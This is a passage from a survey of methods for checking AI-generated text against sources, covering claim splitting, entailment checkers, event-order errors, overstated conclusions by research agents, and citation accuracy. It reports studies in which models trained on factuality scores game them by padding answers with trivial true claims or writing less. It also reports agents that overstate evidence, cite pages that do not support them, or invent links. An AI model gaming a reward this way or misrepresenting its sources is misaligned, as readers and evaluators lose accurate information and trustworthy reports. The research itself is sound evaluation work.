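Li, Wu and Cui (2026) studied the question in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, using 6,093 Wikipedia sentences from the proposition collection by Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues. Three annotators had split each sentence into propositions. On the test sentences, one annotator's proposition count differed from another's by about two on average, and the counts had a correlation of 0.735.

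A simple statistical model that saw only a sentence's embedding predicted the reference count of propositions with a correlation of 0.827, which was statistically indistinguishable from the agreement between annotators. Sentence length accounted for much of this correlation, since counting words and pieces of words gave 0.810. To remove the effect of length, Li and colleagues compared pairs of equally long sentences with different numbers of propositions. Three versions of the predictor picked the sentence with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

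The predictor was least reliable on long sentences, where advice on splitting would be most useful. For sentences with eleven or more propositions, its average predictions were between 9.1 and 9.5. The study also did not test whether matching the human count leads to better verdicts, and the work on training splitters suggests that the best count depends partly on the entailment model.

Checking a part is easier than extracting it. An entailment model classified propositions as belonging to a given sentence or not with 92.8% accuracy. It accepted 98.1% of the real propositions, but also 16.0% of propositions taken from other sentences in the same document. For example, it accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor" as part of a sentence that began "He began his acting career in short films". The model is accurate enough for the filter that Wanner and colleagues recommend, although the test used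 propositions from other sentences rather than the subtle rewording errors a language model might make.

### When splitting pays

Splitting helps most when a small entailment model has to judge long sentences, provided that the parts keep their context and the checker can find evidence for each one. It helps little with short claims, where a rigid splitter can make the verdict much worse. The rule for combining the verdicts should also tolerate an occasional mistake.

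For stronger models, the evidence is thinner and less consistent. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points in the *MiniCheck* test, which suggests that it did not need splitting for typical claims. On Kamoi and colleagues' Wikipedia data, however, GPT-4 with the correct evidence was right about 92% of single parts but only 77% of whole sentences. If it judged three parts separately, with independent errors and 92% accuracy on both supported and unsupported parts, it would pass 0.92³, or 78%, of fully supported sentences and fail about 93% of sentences with one unsupported part. Its overall accuracy would be about 88% if a third of the sentences were fully supported, as in the development data, and the rest had one unsupported part each. Kamoi and colleagues did not report such a test, but the estimate suggests that splitting could help even a strong model with complicated sentences.

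With splitting and the check against the full claim, Qwen3-14B, the largest model in *The Warrant Gap*, also became more accurate when the evidence came from several documents. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 79.2% on one collection and from 56.0% to 67.5% on another. On FEVER it fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.0%. Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second pass, since the direct method used only one.

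None of these experiments used a frontier model from late 2026. Such a model can probably judge an ordinary sentence against a short source without splitting it, so the main reason to split is to locate the error. The model could instead name the unsupported words, but Verma's legal tests showed that a model's explanation can sound confident and be wrong. A reader can check a separate verdict on each part more easily than an explanation.

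An operator can get some of the benefit of splitting with fewer verdicts by judging whole sentences first and splitting only those that fail. If each of 100 sentences has three parts and 20 sentences fail, this takes 160 verdicts instead of 300. But if the first check misses an error, that sentence is never split.

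## What part-by-part checks miss

A checker can pass a misleading text even if it splits every sentence cleanly, finds the right evidence and judges every part correctly. True statements can together imply something false, or suggest a conclusion that the evidence is too mixed to support. A text can also leave out important information or rely on a source that is wrong.

### True facts in a false order

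*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. A checker that looks up each event separately finds nothing wrong, because every event still happened.

To test how well checkers catch this, they built a collection of 1,303 cases called MontageLie from summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each summary into a chronological list of events. A program then shuffled the list by a controlled amount:

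shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events)

In the easiest cases, 80% to 90% of the pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15%. GPT-4o mini then wrote the story one event at a time, with instructions to treat each new event as happening after the last. The resulting text therefore presents the wrong order as the real one, which a flashback would not do. People checked 200 of these texts and found that, at every level of difficulty, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original summary and at least 98% left the events themselves unchanged.

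They scored each method by AUROC, where guessing gets 50. The best method that read the whole text, a simple prompt to GPT-4o mini, averaged 64.2. The best method that checked smaller units worked sentence by sentence and averaged 56.6. FActScore, which used the same model to judge facts separately, averaged 50.5, nearly 14 points below the whole-text prompt.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called DoveScore. It splits the text into events and descriptions, and checks each against the source. A language model then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists, and the final score is:

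DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of the facts that are events. Suppose a source says that Galileo discovered Ganymede, then dedicated a book on Jupiter's moons to the Medici family, and then became the Medici court's mathematician. A generated text puts the appointment first, as if the court had paid for the discovery, and adds that Ganymede is a moon of Jupiter. All four facts pass, so the FActScore is 100%. But two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so the order score is 1/3. Three of the four facts are events, so α is 3/4 and the DoveScore is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4, or 50%.

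On MontageLie, DoveScore averaged 65.3, far better than FActScore but only a point better than asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text. On the hardest cases, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini (57.9 against 58.6). It also compares only the order of events, so a text that keeps the right order but wrongly implies that one event caused the next would get a perfect score. If the text states the cause outright, with a word like "because", a good splitter can extract the causal claim as a subclaim to check.

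Someone who reads the source from start to finish will probably notice the wrong order, but someone who looks up each event separately will miss it, as the checker does. Advocates of checking parts can reply that an operator can add a whole-text check, and that a better model should perform it better. In the Qwen3 family, the average score rose from 50.9 for the smallest model to 63.5 for the largest. A current frontier model would probably score well above that, but the study included none.

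### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Research agents, programs that search for documents and write long reports with citations, often have to draw one conclusion from many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term *smoothing* for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

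In one of their examples, a report on image generation concluded that models that build images from tokens look more promising than diffusion models. One cited paper does report that people preferred a token model's images to a diffusion model's. But in a table in the same paper, the diffusion model scores higher on a standard test, and another cited paper's results favour the token approach only under certain conditions.

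An ordinary checker would very likely pass this conclusion, because it looks for support and would find it. When the checker keeps only the highest score across all chunks of the sources, one favourable passage is enough, however many others qualify it. Checking for contradictions as well helps only a little, since a passage can limit a claim without contradicting it. Splitting the text into separate claims doesn't help either, because the overstatement is in a single claim.

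Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any hedges intact.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches every cited document for supporting evidence, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it.
3. The system lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates.
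4. It files each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, so that the findings for and against are side by side.
5. GPT-5 scores the conclusion from 1 to 5. A 1 can stand as written, a 3 lacks an important qualification, and a 5 needs replacing.

Singha Roy and colleagues ran this on seven systems and four sets of research questions, and counted a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set. The two GPT-5.6 models did best, at no more than 32%, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were between 45% and 60%. Gemini Deep Research was worst, at 85% to 93%. One report, for example, stated that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data while strictly preserving privacy. According to the cited documents, the method only reduces the problem, and privacy attacks are still possible.

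These shares are probably too high. A human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions confirmed only 62% of those that GPT-5 had marked as materially overstated. GPT-5 also exaggerated the gap between systems, giving average scores of 1.71 to GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.04 to Gemini, while the annotator gave 1.96 and 2.71. But both ranked the systems in the same order, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than GPT-5 agreed with one of them.

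The agents overstate conclusions partly because they barely read their sources. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets of about 600 characters, which are usually too short to include a paper's limitations. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the strength of the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone reduced overstatement nearly as much.

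Searching may also make answers sound more certain. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, gave 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o mini, with and without web search, and to Google's AI Overviews. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o mini's answers without search and 1.5% with it. The figure for AI Overviews was 1.0%, but a different model writes those, so search may not explain the whole difference from 2.5%.

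This is weak evidence of overstatement. Words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, though less sharply. More importantly, the comparison is with answers from memory, not with the sources, and a model that has just found the date of a battle on a reliable page has good reason to drop the "perhaps". A 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which Singha Roy and colleagues cite, is better evidence. The study compared summaries with the original scientific texts and found that language models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralise.

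Reading the documents behind a report would expose most overstated conclusions, but on one set of questions, those for a typical report ran to about 78,000 words for Luna and 255,000 for Gemini. A reader who opens only the citation that best supports an overstated conclusion will be more convinced of it. Ten ordinary search results are at least likely to show that the sources disagree.

Defenders of checking can point to SmoothScore, which also searches for counter-evidence and judges all the evidence together. The evidence it collects can also help with corrections. When Luna and Sonnet 5 used it to revise their reports, the reports gained 4.4 and 12.0 points on criteria written for judging overall quality. These gains were slightly larger than those from using the full documents, and the models had a tenth to a fifth as much text to process.

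### Safe facts and missing ones

A model can easily raise a score that counts supported facts without giving the reader more information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained a small language model from Mistral to fill biographies with obvious statements, such as that a footballer "is part of a football squad". These biographies had a FActScore of 83%, compared with 54% for the same model's normal biographies. A version trained to repeat itself scored 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82% by writing obvious statements.

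Core is a filter that sits between the splitter and the entailment model. It keeps only subclaims that add something, under two main constraints: the original sentence must support nearly all the chosen subclaims, and no chosen subclaim may entail another. Among the sets that meet these conditions, it picks the one with the highest total weight, where the weight of a subclaim c is:

weight(c) = −log P(c | H)

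H is a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the category, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". P is a model's estimate of how likely the subclaim c is, given those statements. With natural logarithms, a subclaim that is 95% likely has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6.

Splitting the Ganymede sentence into five parts raised its score from 67% to 80%, but two of those parts only repeat information in others. "Galileo discovered Ganymede in 1610" entails "Galileo discovered Ganymede", and "Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System" entails "Ganymede is a moon". Core should keep the more informative statement of each pair, along with the false one about the atmosphere. Two of these three statements are supported, so the score returns to 67%.

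In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the Core filter cut the score for obvious biographies from 83% to 36% and for repetitive ones from 78% to 22%, while the score for normal biographies fell by about four points. The score for GPT-2's obvious biographies fell below 1%. Core removes padding, but it can't detect when a biography of a president omits the presidency.

The problem gets worse when developers train a model to raise such a score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the share of its claims that VeriScore counted as supported. That share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-4o rated the new answers better than the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for the number of supported claims raised the share to 74.5%, while the rate at which GPT-4o rated the new answers better fell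 to 36.9%.

In an early experiment, for example, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Every part of that answer would pass a checker. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by adding a reward for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's. The share of supported claims stayed at 68.1%, and GPT-4o now preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

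The correction may work less well than that suggests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others. In their version of it, the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term. On a shared set of tests, none of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one high score that came from answering in a word or so. Their version of the method by Chen and colleagues had only a tenth of the original training, so this does not refute it.

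Amatya and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant claims had raised scores in their own tests. For methods that gave long answers, removing those claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

A model can also get a high score by writing less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded two small models only when every sentence in an answer had support. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but its coverage of the points a good answer should contain fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. The other model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, went from 19.4 factual sentences per answer to 8.6, and its coverage fell by more than half.

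Their remedy is a checklist for each question, with required and optional points. The reward becomes:

reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R

G is 1 if every sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, C is the score for covering the checklist, and R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers to 27.3% and its coverage to 49.9%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, coverage reached 54.6%, but only 9.7% of the answers were fully supported. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar attempt to reward both coverage and truth, with a checklist of facts drawn up before training.

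These checklists are defenders' best answer to omissions, but someone has to decide what belongs on them. Wang and colleagues used language models to choose the items, and these may miss the same things as the model being checked. A hospital could have doctors write a list for discharge summaries, since the required contents hardly vary, but nobody can write one for every question people type into a search engine.

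An answer can also cite a source and make little use of it. Huang and colleagues measured how well each cited page matched the facts in the answer. In Google's AI Overviews, forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited beside them, and pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below. It is often sensible to ignore a forum post, but ignoring a critical review is more worrying because citing it suggests that the answer reflects the criticism.

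Readers can tell without a source that facts about immigration law don't explain who Leon Wildes is. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the answer shows them. Readers who go to the documents will find what the answer left out if the search returned a page that includes it.

### When the source is false

If a web page contains the false claim that Ganymede has a thick atmosphere, the page entails the third part of the Ganymede sentence, and the sentence's score rises from 67% to 100%. As with the advice to put glue on pizza, the entailment model's output is correct and the error is in the source.

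*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, found that a single misleading document can lead to false conclusions in an agent's final report. SmoothScore would not necessarily catch such errors, because it searches only the documents that the report cites and instructs its judge that the supplied evidence "is the entire universe". If the misleading document is the only one on the point, the false conclusion fits the evidence.

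Searching more widely for support doesn't solve the problem, because it is also more likely to turn up pages that repeat a false claim. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the others are probably true details that Wikipedia leaves out, but some may be errors that web pages repeat, and a support score can't distinguish between them.

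Reading the document helps less with this error than with the others, because the document contains the same false statement. The reader may notice that the page is old, anonymous or a joke, but a well-written page with a wrong number has no such signs. Direct retrieval would then pass on the mistake just as a checked answer would.

An operator can also check the sources themselves, by limiting the collection to approved documents, rejecting old pages on subjects that change, or searching for pages that disagree. Such a search works only if someone has published a correction and the search finds it. Counting the pages on each side is also risky, because ten pages that copied the same error are no better evidence than one.

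## Whether answers written from retrieved documents still need checking

Answers from the first widely used products that wrote from retrieved documents still needed checking, even though a model that writes only from such documents should have support for every sentence. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, and had people compare the answers with the pages they cited. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

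The first average is low partly because of YouChat, whose citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences. The other three services scored between 58.7% and 68.7%. One answer said the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the Solar System, but the cited NASA page said only that Webb had confirmed its first such planet.

Readers could not rely on their impressions to find the badly cited answers. YouChat had the worst citations and the highest ratings for usefulness, while Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings. Liu and colleagues suspect that services that copied closely from their sources earned better citation scores but included text that did not quite answer the question.

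### Working links and failed fact checks

Models from late 2025 and early 2026 nearly always cite a working page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the statement. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, using 130 questions from two existing collections. Software extracted each citation from the finished reports, fetched the page and applied three tests:

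1. Does the link open a readable page?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the statement?
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the statement?

A language model judged the second and third tests. A statement failed the third if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge unsure. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Passes fact check |
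|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The eleven frontier models passed the fact check between 39% and 77% of the time. Newer models did not reliably score higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

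Two details of the method could make these scores too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it as well, though the cited page may not have been meant to support them. Onweller and colleagues also cut the source text to 5,000 characters for the topic test. They state no limit for the fact check, but if the same one applied, a fact further down a long page would have counted as missing. The sample may also be smaller than the full 130 questions. The models' rates of producing a valid report are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30 questions in the main comparison.

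The judge is a further source of error. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but do not report how often it agreed with people. Suppose it was right 80% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, which is roughly how well frontier models match human labels on LLM-AggreFact. If m is the measured pass rate, the true share of supported statements is then:

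s = (m − 0.2) / 0.6

Correcting for the judge's errors lowers GPT-5.4's score from 48% to 46%, so those errors can't explain why it is low. The same correction raises Claude Opus 4.5's score from 77% to 95%. The best model's citations may therefore be much better than measured, while the poor results are probably real.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

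| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by 22, an average of 42 points, which the paper's abstract gives as 42%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic at least 92% of the time.

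The researchers blame information overload, arguing that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but a longer search may also lead to a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment does not separate the two effects, and the figures for two tool calls probably rest on few citations. Still, the results suggest that retrieving more will not make checking unnecessary.

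A later model, Claude Opus 5, had a similar problem in the clinical-guideline test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, though it had usually read text that would have fully supported its claims.

### Support in a page the answer does not cite

When the cited page doesn't support a statement, the statement may have come from a different page that the model retrieved. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team collected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek from 613 donors. They also sent 1,000 of the donated prompts directly to recent models from the same companies.

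Researchers split each answer into single claims and looked for support first in the citation right after the claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the search returned but the answer did not cite. The nearest citation supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the platform and setting. Uncited pages supported another 14% to 53% on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's memory.

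Language models then rated how factual the claims were, from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the donated conversations:

| Where the support was | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest citation | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| A retrieved page that the answer did not cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
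| No retrieved page | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims supported only by uncited pages scored almost as well as those supported by cited pages, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a claim is false. Claims with no support scored lowest on every platform and in the tests on the 1,000 prompts, so a checker that flags them directs readers to the right claims.

The size of these differences is uncertain. Amani and colleagues used a different judge for each platform, so the columns aren't comparable, and Claude's score for unsupported claims has a margin of error of almost one point either way. When three annotators scored 30 whole answers for factuality, their agreement was barely better than chance by the study's main measure. The judgements of support are more trustworthy, since the automatic judge matched the majority human verdict 93% of the time, though also on only 30 examples.

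Searching did not always make answers more accurate. On prompts where GPT-5.3-chat searched, its average factuality score was 3.50, compared with 2.81 when the researchers turned search off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

### Which step introduces the error

Research agents can lose a citation at more points because they pass information through several stages. Typically, one agent searches and extracts text, another turns the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* directs the work and assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and describes a way to find the agent that introduced an error.

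For each unsupported sentence in the report, the method starts with the last agent and compares that agent's output only with the material it received. If the material does not support the sentence, the agent hallucinated. If the material does support it, the method checks for a citation error. The agent may have relied on notes that lacked a citation, left out the citation, or kept only some of the citations needed. If the agent made no error, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the test.

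Hirsch and colleagues used this to test three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in reports from MS-Agent and 7.1% in reports from TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. It made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, compared with 70.8% for the note-writing agent, but its mistakes went straight into the report.

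About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Since the three systems are built similarly, Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the design, though they did not test the same system with different models.

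A checker that compares each sentence only with its cited page will flag both kinds of error, although one is fixed by deleting the statement and the other by restoring a lost citation. An operator who saves all the retrieved pages can search them for support before deleting anything.

The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied from a single document, and only 3.8% of these extracts contained mistakes. When the researchers gave the orchestrator the extracts in place of the notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a set of 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share almost as much, to 69.6%. The quality of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gains could be considerably smaller or larger, and about three in ten sentences still lacked adequate support even in the improved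 reports.

The diagnosis depends on GPT-5 mini, which matched the final human label for 76% of 50 test sentences. This agreement is enough to show a developer which part of a system to fix first, but not to determine the cause of any one error.

### Invented references

Some citations lead nowhere because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and agents had produced for 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. To separate invented pages from dead ones, the researchers looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy of the page, and 3% to 13% of all links fell into this group.

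Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high. The archive does not cover every page, so a real page missing from it would be counted as invented. Some links may also have failed only because a site blocked the software or responded too slowly. When the team opened 600 unclear links from a related test in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or a blocked one.

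Invented links were more common from agents that carry out long research tasks (10.7%) than from models with ordinary web search (4.8%), mostly because of one product, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (13.3%). The rate for OpenAI's research agent was 3.5%, and about two thirds of its broken links were to pages that had once existed.

The share of broken links also varied by subject. In a larger test on experts' questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links for medicine and healthcare were broken, compared with 4.0% for mathematics.

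Newer models may invent fewer links. Amani and colleagues found rates of 2% or less for search results that the answers cited, but they counted a link as invented only if the site reported that the page did not exist. Rao and colleagues also counted several other kinds of failure, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Broken links are the easiest citation problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and checks the archive, and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of links. A working link is only the first of the three tests that Onweller and colleagues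 used, so GPT-5.4 could pass it every time and still fail the fact check on more than half of its citations.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation can pass all three tests and still give a false account of where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the document supports the claim. They call it *faithful* only if three conditions hold:

- the document was among those the model retrieved;
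- the document supports the claim;
- the document had a causal effect on the claim.

Under this definition, a citation that software adds after the answer is finished cannot be faithful, however well it supports the statement. Retrieving first makes a faithful citation possible but does not guarantee one. Wallat and colleagues planted short phrases from Command R+'s answers in other documents. Besides the random and uncited documents described earlier, they used documents that the model had already cited for a different statement, and the model cited 55% of these for the planted phrase.

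The planted phrase might have given the model enough information to answer, which would make the new citation reasonable. To test this, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. It reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given documents it had originally cited. So most of the altered documents probably did not contain the claim, but the gap is smaller than the researchers expected, and some of the citations they counted as unfaithful may have been legitimate.

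*How Do LLMs Cite?* approaches the question from inside the model. The experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital. In the other, the document was about something else. The researchers then copied the output of single internal components from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

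score = (preference after the swap − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that the swap fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Much of the model's decision whether to cite depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. An early part of the network marked the repeated name, and later parts built on that signal. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore use partly separate processes to work out the answer and to decide whether to cite, which would help explain why a few planted words could change a citation.

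Strengthening the components the researchers had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, and weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But on questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right set from 0.1% to only 2.4%. The findings come from one small model answering short factual questions, so they may not hold for a frontier model writing a long report.

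Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared a model with three existing search agents trained from it with such rewards. The agents cited planted phrases about as often as the original model, and one slightly more often. This makes sense because an agent earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it found the answer in a document or remembered it.

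An entailment model cannot detect any of this, because its only inputs are the finished statement and the document. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that answers from memory should omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. That would be more honest, but the model would have to identify where its answer came from.

### Writing first or retrieving first

Retrieving first has some advantages over finding sources afterwards. In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked experts in 32 fields to write 2,177 questions and then judge answers to their own questions. GPT-4 wrote some of the answers from retrieved passages and others from memory, with a search for evidence afterwards.

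The systems that retrieved first provided complete support for a claim more often than those that searched afterwards, but they gave no citation for 18% of the claims that needed one. The systems that searched afterwards attached evidence to every claim because they were designed to. Always attaching evidence can make a system look better sourced, even though a missing citation is more useful to a reader than one that doesn't support the claim.

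The comparison somewhat favours systems that retrieve first, because the experts did not judge the questions these systems declined to answer. They declined 23% of questions when they used Google and 38% when they used a fixed collection of web pages, while the systems that wrote first never declined.

Across all the systems, about 35% of medical claims and about 31% of legal claims lacked complete support. For about 51% of the medical claims, the experts also did not consider the sources fully reliable. The model is old, but a better model writing from the same pages would still have the problem with sources.

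Saxena and colleagues compared citing sources during writing with citing them afterwards on four collections of questions and claims. The clearest trade-off between correctness and coverage, the share of expected sources that appeared in the output, was on FEVER, a collection of short factual claims. Citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but only 27% for coverage, while citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and 74% for coverage.

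These figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%. Yet coverage was 27%, even though the paper defines it almost the same way as recall. The trade-off was also smaller on the other collections. On one set of open questions, citing afterwards was better on both measures, with 42% correctness and 75% coverage against 21% and 37% for the other approach. On a collection of scientific texts, the two approaches were nearly equal.

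Citing afterwards also did modestly better with human judges, who found every claim properly supported in 78% of its outputs, compared with 69% for citing during writing. Nearly all the methods used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the order might be reversed with a stronger model.

Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval itself had a larger effect. On FEVER, giving the model retrieved documents raised the correctness of citations made during writing from 27% to 77%. Retrieval is therefore worth having whichever order an operator chooses. But 77% is too low to publish answers unchecked, and the later audits of commercial models found many unsupported statements even though the models could search the web.

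### Showing the documents alone

In most of these failures, a generated sentence goes beyond what the cited page supports, the citation belongs to another page, or the cited page does not exist. A service that shows passages from its own index, with enough context, avoids the first two problems and does not need to generate page addresses. The results are therefore evidence that generated answers need checking even when the model has retrieved good documents, but not evidence against showing those documents directly.

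These results partly support reading the retrieved documents instead of the generated text. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, between 81% and 96% of the frontier models' citations led to a page on the right topic, so someone who ignored the generated report could have used its citations as a fairly good reading list. However, the unreliable medical sources that the experts found are a problem whether people read the report or the documents. None of these studies asked people to answer the same questions from the documents alone, so they do not show how many mistakes readers would have made.

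## What each course costs readers and operators

Reading a generated answer saves people the time they would spend finding what they need in documents, but they lose some of that time again if they check the sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of these two amounts of time. In its study, people rated answers that ranged from plain excerpts to free writing.

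### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues define five kinds of answer by how the text relates to its sources. The examples below are invented answers to "Is Ganymede larger than Titan?", based on the three-sentence passage about the two moons.

| Kind | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | Only text from the sources | The passage itself |
| Quotation | Exact quotations, joined by a few other words | Ganymede "is the largest moon in the Solar System" and Titan is "the second largest". |
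| Paraphrase | The same information in new words | No moon in the Solar System is bigger than Ganymede, and Titan comes second. |
| Entailed text | No more information than the sources, but possibly less | Yes, Ganymede is larger than Titan. |
| Free synthesis | May add claims without a source | Yes, and Ganymede is also larger than the planet Mercury. |

A paraphrase must follow from the quotations it cites, taken together, and must also entail them. Entailed text only has to follow from its quotations, so the writer can drop details and draw conclusions.

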